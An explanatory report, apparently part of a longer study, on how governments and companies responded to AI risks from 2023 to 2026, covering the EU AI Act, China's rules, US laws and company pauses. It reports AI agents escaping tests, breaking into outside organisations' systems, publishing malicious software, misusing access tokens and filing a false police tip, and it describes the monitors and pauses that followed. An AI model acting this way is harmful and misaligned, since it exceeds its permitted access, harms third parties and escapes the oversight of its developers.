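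The deal added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer has to document its models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) explains. Very few models exceeded that threshold when the negotiators chose it, but the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025.

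### From duties to the power to enforce them

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The dates below come from *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the amended text, and from a summary by the law firm CMS.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
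| 2 August 2026 | Power to enforce those duties; notices for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems |
| 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and policing |
| 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

So for a year, developers of general-purpose models had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code on how to comply, but Meta did not. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, order independent evaluations that include access to source code, and fine companies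 up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It already had serious incidents to ask about. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. A member of the European Parliament who had helped to write the Act complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

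The Act may not even apply to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' testing. The Commission can reasonably reply that, under the Act's preamble, developers of the riskiest models should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. No court has settled the question. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also criticises the Act because its most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build its own capacity to check.

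### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start. It gave developers 16 more months to comply for high-risk uses and 12 more for regulated products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reason for the amendment, which is that both the technical standards companies needed in order to comply and the national authorities meant to check compliance were late. European standards bodies were supposed to finish their work in the spring of 2025. Member states had until August 2025 to set up their authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of a contact point. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost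 innovation* (2026) also presented the amendment as part of a broader drive to make Europe more competitive. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 large European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital law, which they considered a historic retreat on fundamental rights. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* likewise calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation, and links an exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. There was still a decent case for delay, because without standards companies would have paid consultants to guess what the law required, and some would have guessed wrong. But the EU and its member states had caused the unreadiness themselves, and then used a missed deadline to justify a later one.

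The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its developer significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, and the extra 16 months allow many more such tools to qualify. However, the Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office wider powers over products that developers build on their own models.

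### A ban in eleven months

The same amendment contains the EU's fastest piece of AI legislation. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children. In mid-January, after several governments threatened action and two blocked Grok, X said it would stop the chatbot from editing pictures of real people in this way. Reporters later found gaps in the safeguards. The Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

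The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus did not mention such images. Members of the European Parliament added a ban during the negotiations, and the two sides agreed to it on 7 May. The ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

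The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but there were other bad signs. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. APA-OTS's *Schilling/van Sparrentak/Grüne* (2026) reported that Austria had missed the deadline for naming an authority by 16 months, and that 81 members of the Parliament had asked the Commission to enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.

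Eleven months also understates how long the EU took to respond, because the danger was much older than Grok. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude turned photographs of women into fake nudes, and its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports. In September 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a similar app on photographs of more than 20 girls. Counted from DeepNude, the response took almost seven and a half years. Lawmakers were also lucky that an amendment to the AI Act was already under negotiation when the Grok scandal broke, since a separate law would almost certainly have taken longer.

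### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did not need a new law to act against ChatGPT, because the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had applied since 2018. On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy almost at once.

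The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI published clearer notices, gave Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. These were small improvements, and they left open the harder question of whether OpenAI could lawfully train on data about millions of people. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed.

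The order also disrupted programmers' work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half over the first two working days. It then recovered, probably because many people got around the block with software that hid their location. The order succeeded as a stopgap for privacy, but it could not have done much more, because the GDPR governs personal data and a model could be dangerous without mishandling any.

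### China's generative-AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Seven agencies issued the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

The rules apply to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect personal information, take steps against discrimination and label artificial images and video. Their systems must uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August.

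Much of this regulatory system already existed. China had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and regulators had signed rules on deepfakes five days before ChatGPT was released. The Chinese government had also long made it a priority to control what people can read online, so officials already saw a machine that could write anything as a problem.

The rules leave out AI that companies and laboratories develop or use without offering it to the public. They do not specifically require testing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or could escape human control. China's official AI safety framework, first published in September 2024, discusses loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. Regulators' technical requirements, published in February 2024, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them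 about forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content.

The public had one month to comment on China's draft rules. The EU had spent about four months consulting on its White Paper alone, and its Parliament and governments then argued over the EU draft for more than two and a half years. China's short consultation still changed the rules a good deal. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and would have given companies three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final version asked for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month limit and exempted research. Companies and academics had evidently persuaded the regulator that parts of the draft were unworkable.

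Groups with other complaints had much less chance of changing the rules, because nobody in China could realistically campaign against the political controls or ask an independent court to strike them down. Terms such as "core socialist values" stayed vague, which gives companies a reason to make their chatbots refuse anything risky. The government also called the rules "interim", so it expected to revise them. Issuing interim rules is a sensible way to act early, though it suits a government that can change them without asking a parliament.

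### Where the time went

The table splits each response into the three lags, rounded to the nearest half month, so the rows may not add up exactly. For the EU's high-risk rules, the first warning is a May 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that software used by American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

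| Response | First warning or harm | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | ChatGPT's release | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| China's generative-AI rules | ChatGPT's release | 4½ | 3 | 1 | 8½ |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | 6½ | 12 | 25½ | 44 |
| EU nudification ban | Grok scandal | 1 | 5½ | 5 | 11 |
| EU high-risk rules | ProPublica's investigation | 38 | 59 | 41½ | 138½ |

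The recognition lags end with the Garante's order, China's draft, the Parliament's position of June 2023, the Commission's investigation of X and von der Leyen's promise of 2019. Other events could be chosen. For example, the Council had accepted the need to cover general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed, and using that earlier date would shorten the EU's recognition lag and lengthen its decision lag. The last total assumes that the EU does not postpone the high-risk rules again.

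Italy, China and the EU all recognised within about six months that ChatGPT raised problems they had to deal with. The EU fell behind afterwards, and more than half of its 44 months came after the law passed. At the doubling time of four to seven months given earlier, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double six to eleven times in 44 months.

### Would an earlier law have fitted?

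If the EU had passed the Commission's draft in a quick 18 months, it would have finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the law would have contained no duties for the models behind it. Lawmakers would have had to reopen the law almost immediately. The Omnibus took only eight months, so a fast amendment is possible, but its main purpose was to relax duties that industry wanted relaxed. An amendment to impose new duties on OpenAI and Mistral would have met the resistance that France, Germany and Italy put up in 2023.

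The long negotiation therefore improved the rules for general-purpose models, but it did much less for people whom software rejects for a job or a loan. The 2021 draft already covered hiring and lending software, and ChatGPT did not change the reasons for regulating it. An earlier law, even an imperfect one, would have been better for these people and would have made the EU start setting up its authorities sooner.

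The Commission can adapt parts of the Act without a new law. It may change the computing threshold or add high-risk uses unless the Parliament or Council objects, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits without ratifying a new treaty. The threshold may need to change soon. It is based on the computation used in training, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly improve through techniques applied after the initial training, including using more computation for each answer. This extra computation could make a model considerably more capable without bringing it any closer to the 10²⁵ threshold.

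The exemption for testing is harder to change, because it is part of the Act's basic scope and would need another amendment. China's rules have a similar gap. Both sets of rules mainly govern models that have reached customers, but the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested.

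## The United States and frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: state laws, emergency orders and company pauses

Congress has debated AI safety since 2023, but no federal law governs how American companies must test AI models, even though models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, each after a long fight. Meanwhile, the president, the Commerce Department and the companies have sometimes acted within days, using powers they already had.

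### From Biden's order to the 2026 elections

The United States responded quickly at first. On 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. That threshold was ten times the one the EU later chose. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. But any president can cancel a predecessor's order, and Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

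In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. From January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill over the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule based on size would miss smaller models that could be just as dangerous, and would give the public a false sense of security. His first point was fair, and the EU's computing threshold has the same weakness. But the bill would have covered models still in training or testing, which the EU and Chinese rules mostly leave out.

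Newsom signed a weaker bill by the same senator exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it doesn't require an audit or a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with this law and the EU's. It covers the models OpenAI has released but only some of the risks from models the company uses internally.

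New York's legislature passed a similar act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California took almost 23 months to go from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force, long enough for the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double three to six times. Governor Newsom's veto of the first bill added about a year, and the law that eventually passed requires less than the bill he vetoed.

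Congress has spent much of its time on AI debating whether states should regulate it at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The companies now say they want federal rules. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acts, supports four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

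Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They could pass a safety law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Their committees can act sooner because they can subpoena a company's documents without the president's agreement. Such subpoenas might shorten the next recognition lag even if no law passes.

### Two models withdrawn in three days

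On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. No law required this, and Anthropic presumably gave up much revenue.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the government's first formal step. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, then design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. The government would get access up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, it could hardly have done so, because a mandatory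 scheme would need authority from either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Developers might also argue in court that requiring a licence to publish a model restricts free speech.

Ten days later the government stopped a release anyway. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its new Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict the two models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners, but in practice Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July.

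Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) apparently prompted it, and the department had no agreed test or threshold to measure the jailbreak against. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

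The legal basis was weak too. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Harvard Law Review points out that potential access to them is not a release under the department's own guidance. The department might have controlled the model itself instead, but the category that would have covered it came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

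Even so, three days from launch to withdrawal is very fast, and a formal test would probably have taken longer. The episode showed that the government can stop a model that runs on one company's computers.

OpenAI soon came under the same pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of users vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and an October article in Lawfare took a similar view. Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is sensible, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them. But if the standard is also secret,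 outsiders can't judge whether it would catch the next dangerous model.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

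The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the auditor requirement by signing a contract. Under the California bill that Newsom vetoed, large developers would have had to hire auditors a year earlier.

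Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Until that happens, only the state laws place lasting duties on developers.

| Measure | In effect | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports on the training and safety tests of the largest models |
| California's law | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
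| New York's act | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $3 million |
| Trump's executive order | Since June 2026 | Nothing from developers, who may volunteer models for review |
| Export-control action | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Withdrawal of two models, on disputed legal grounds |
| White House accord | Since September 2026 | Nothing |

### How long the companies took to notice

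In 2026 AI companies often took months to notice what their own models had done, and governments could not respond to incidents that nobody had noticed. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began when several OpenAI models got out of a test through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers downloaded and ran. Another concluded in its written reasoning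 that a company was real but kept attacking it. The most recent model broke into a company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search missed an earlier incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company came across it in August while preparing records for an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

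The search was for signs of hacking, and a less dramatic incident took longer to find. Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted an invented witness report. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator followed it up, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

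| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 23 and 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

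Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that some cases involved other government sites, run by federal, state and local agencies, and that the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. In one case, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

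OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, up to about four months earlier. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Agents also took public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Google was no quicker to disclose an incident in May, when its Gemini model guessed passwords to get into three companies' websites. It said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incident in September.

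None of these incidents did much damage, but the dates count against the adaptation premise because most of the delay came before the company knew. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and 11 more to publish it. California's 15-day limit would not have helped, since it starts only when the company discovers an incident. It also covers only critical incidents, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, and an unread tip in a spam folder is probably not one.

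Anthropic started its search because a competitor had published an embarrassing report, so the competitor's disclosure shortened Anthropic's recognition lag. Near-accident reports work the same way in aviation, but pilots have well-established channels for filing them, while AI companies were still improvising. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

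Automatic detection could cut the lag much further. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it happens and alerts a person.

### Pauses that the companies chose

In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that if a model could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, experts told Fortune (2026) that a model might already have passed this limit.

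OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first halt in development over safety, according to Fortune. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company also said it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. The new version may be stricter, but if a company can rewrite a limit after reaching it, the limit is more a statement of intent than a rule.

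The new monitoring system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the training run. The monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which is a lot for something no law requires. Part of the system reads a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this does not always accurately reflect the model's motives.

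OpenAI paused again in September. Condon reported that the pause came hours after the 25 September disclosure about government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, instead dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model having gained limited internet access. On either account, the pause lasted less than two weeks.

The controls that followed are more substantial than the pauses. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which models can operate tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails. Like the exchange's Stop Logic in 2010, the system works because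 all activity passes through one point. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision, and the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months.

OpenAI also wants developers to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents a full safety case, the kind of structured argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal. OpenAI doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

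Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By the time it disclosed the police incident in October, it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The heads of both companies have called for the whole industry to slow down, but neither company has stopped for long while its competitors continue. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China. That week he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI.

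### A warning about encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer American standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, were not affected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery.

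In this case institutions received a warning before any known harm and accepted it almost at once. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch to the new standards. The remedy was also ready, because the US standards agency had published the first of those standards in August 2024, after eight years of work. As with the research on MERS, work done to prepare for one danger proved useful against another.

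Installing the remedy is the slow part. In February 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced a weakness in SHA-1, an algorithm that browsers used to check that a website was genuine. The main browsers stopped accepting it for that purpose in early 2017, about the time researchers first exploited the weakness in practice. The change took twelve years, which was just soon enough because the attack required so much computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, but many hospitals and small banks will take much longer. Since two companies found weaknesses independently, a third developer or a foreign government might find them too. If the flaws affect encryption, an attacker who records messages today could read them later, even if their owners install the remedy in the meantime.

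### Lawsuits, insurers and investors

Lawsuits have changed chatbots faster than they changed social media. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued that October, and in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer's death, the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued it over his suicide. Both companies acted before a jury had heard either case. Florida still sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

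Insurers can respond to a risk before courts do, by refusing to cover it or charging more for it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by a fault in one widely used model.

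The exclusions show that insurers noticed the risk early, but they protect only the insurers, whose customers can go on using the same AI without cover. Insurance makes a technology safer when the insurer demands precautions in return for cover, and a few specialist firms now offer AI policies on those terms. But even these firms have no reason to include in their premiums the risk of a catastrophe so large that no insurer would survive to pay the claims.

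Investors have mostly rewarded fast growth. Anthropic's valuation doubled from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, though none of the incidents was public by then. By August 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares. Listing could improve disclosure, since a public company must describe its material risks and shareholders can sue if it hides them. It could also make a pause harder to justify, because shareholders would see the cost in the next quarter's results. Investors do react quickly when a danger threatens something they own. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement of 5 December.

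### Fast decisions without a statute

A defender of the adaptation premise could cite 2026 as fairly good evidence. Incidents that did almost no damage led to two training pauses and expensive new controls, and officials took two models off the market without waiting for Congress. A detailed statute might have worked less well, because legislators writing in 2024 would probably not have anticipated an agent that files a false police report. Similarly, the first draft of the EU's AI Act made no provision for systems like ChatGPT.

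The opposing reading is that almost every fast response in this record depended on someone's willingness to act, and that person could change their mind just as quickly. Biden's reporting rules lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department's action lasted 19 days, and the president who would have to approve the next one thinks fears about AI are overblown. A company that pauses also loses ground to competitors that don't, so companies are probably least willing to pause when competition is closest.

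The second reading is more convincing for a danger that needs a long halt. Officials protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in one weekend under a statute that specifies who has to agree and on what grounds. No American statute does this for frontier AI, and federal law does not specify what evidence should stop a training run or what a company must show before it starts again. OpenAI decided both questions for itself in September and paused for at most eleven days.

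## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The quickest response in the eight cases was automatic, and the slowest, bank capital reform, is unfinished more than 18 years after Lehman Brothers failed. The table compares the cases, and its last column gives the strictest standard each response met: before serious harm, before the harm peaked, or before it became irreversible.

| Case | First credible warning | First effective action | Structural fix | Speed of the harm | "In time"? |
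|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | 1998 for swaps, 2004 for mortgages | September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010; final capital rules still pending | Swaps doubled every 11 months; the panic took days | Before irreversible harm |
| Flash crash; Silicon Valley Bank | Crash of 1987; November 2021 | Within minutes; within a weekend | Price bands, on trial from April 2013 and permanent from 2019; none for bank runs | Minutes; two days | Before serious harm; before the peak |
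| Social media | 2011 for adolescents, 2013 for Myanmar | 2018 | EU duties, August 2023; no comparable US federal law | Facebook's users doubled every nine months until 2012 | Before irreversible harm, except for the Rohingya |
| Containing COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | Taiwan, the same day; Britain, 16 March 2020 | Pandemic agreement, adopted May 2025, not in force | Infections doubled every three to four days | Taiwan, before serious harm; Britain, before the first peak |
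| Vaccines; economic rescue | January 2020; February 2020 | December 2020; March 2020 | The vaccines themselves; none for the economy | Infections as above; share prices fell by a third in five weeks | Before the peak, in rich countries |
| Ozone treaty | June 1974 | Aerosol bans, 1978 | Treaty, September 1987; rich countries stopped production in 1996 | CFC production doubled every seven years | Before the peak |
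| AI rules in the EU and China | November 2022 for chatbots | Italy's order, March 2023 | China, August 2023; EU, enforceable from August 2026 | Length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | Too early to say |
| US and frontier AI | 2023 | April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model | State laws from January 2026; no federal law | As above | Too early to say |

The faster shocks did not consistently have worse outcomes. The flash crash was the fastest and ozone loss the slowest, and both ended fairly well. The flash crash did so because an exchange had already installed an automatic pause, and ozone loss because diplomats had decades to respond.

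### Existing powers and new laws

In six of the eight cases, the quickest official step used existing powers and usually took hours to weeks. The exceptions are social media and ozone, where the first effective steps took years. New laws mostly took much longer. Dodd-Frank came 22 months after Lehman failed, California took almost 23 months to get a frontier AI law into force, and the EU took more than three years to get its AI Act from draft into force.

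A few laws passed very quickly. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescue in 15 days and passed the CARES Act of 2020 in eight, and Australia's parliament passed its minimum age for social media in eight days. The two American laws provided money, and the Australian one gave companies a year to comply. Legislators can evidently move quickly when nobody has to give anything up immediately. China's chatbot rules went from draft to final text in three months because government agencies could issue them without a legislature.

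Institutions can also be extremely slow to use a power they already have. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, has had the authority to set safety standards since the early 1970s. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, averaging seven years and nine months. That average underestimates how long a new standard takes, because it leaves out the ones OSHA had not finished. For example, OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

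OSHA is atypically slow. The Washington Times (2012) reported that its process took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. At those ratios, the other two agencies would average about five years and less than four, respectively. OSHA's own average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s and then fell to 91, which only partly supports the idea that regulation keeps getting slower.

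Deadlines may help. OSHA averaged 55 months on the nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a deadline. But Congress probably sets deadlines for standards that already have political support, and it excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

OSHA also has an emergency power to issue temporary standards without the usual procedure. As of 2012, it had not used this power since 1983, because it found the legally required evidence too hard to assemble. It issued a temporary standard for healthcare in June 2021, 15 months after the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Supreme Court blocked a broader standard for large employers in January 2022.

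The speed of a response therefore depends on whether officials may act first and justify themselves afterwards. The Federal Reserve can lend on the day of a panic, while OSHA has to build a case that will survive in court before it can issue a standard. After the flash crash, the SEC acted early by using pilot programs. It approved the first trading pauses in five weeks. The price bands that replaced them also began as a pilot, in April 2013, and became permanent only in 2019.

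### Whether harm has to come first

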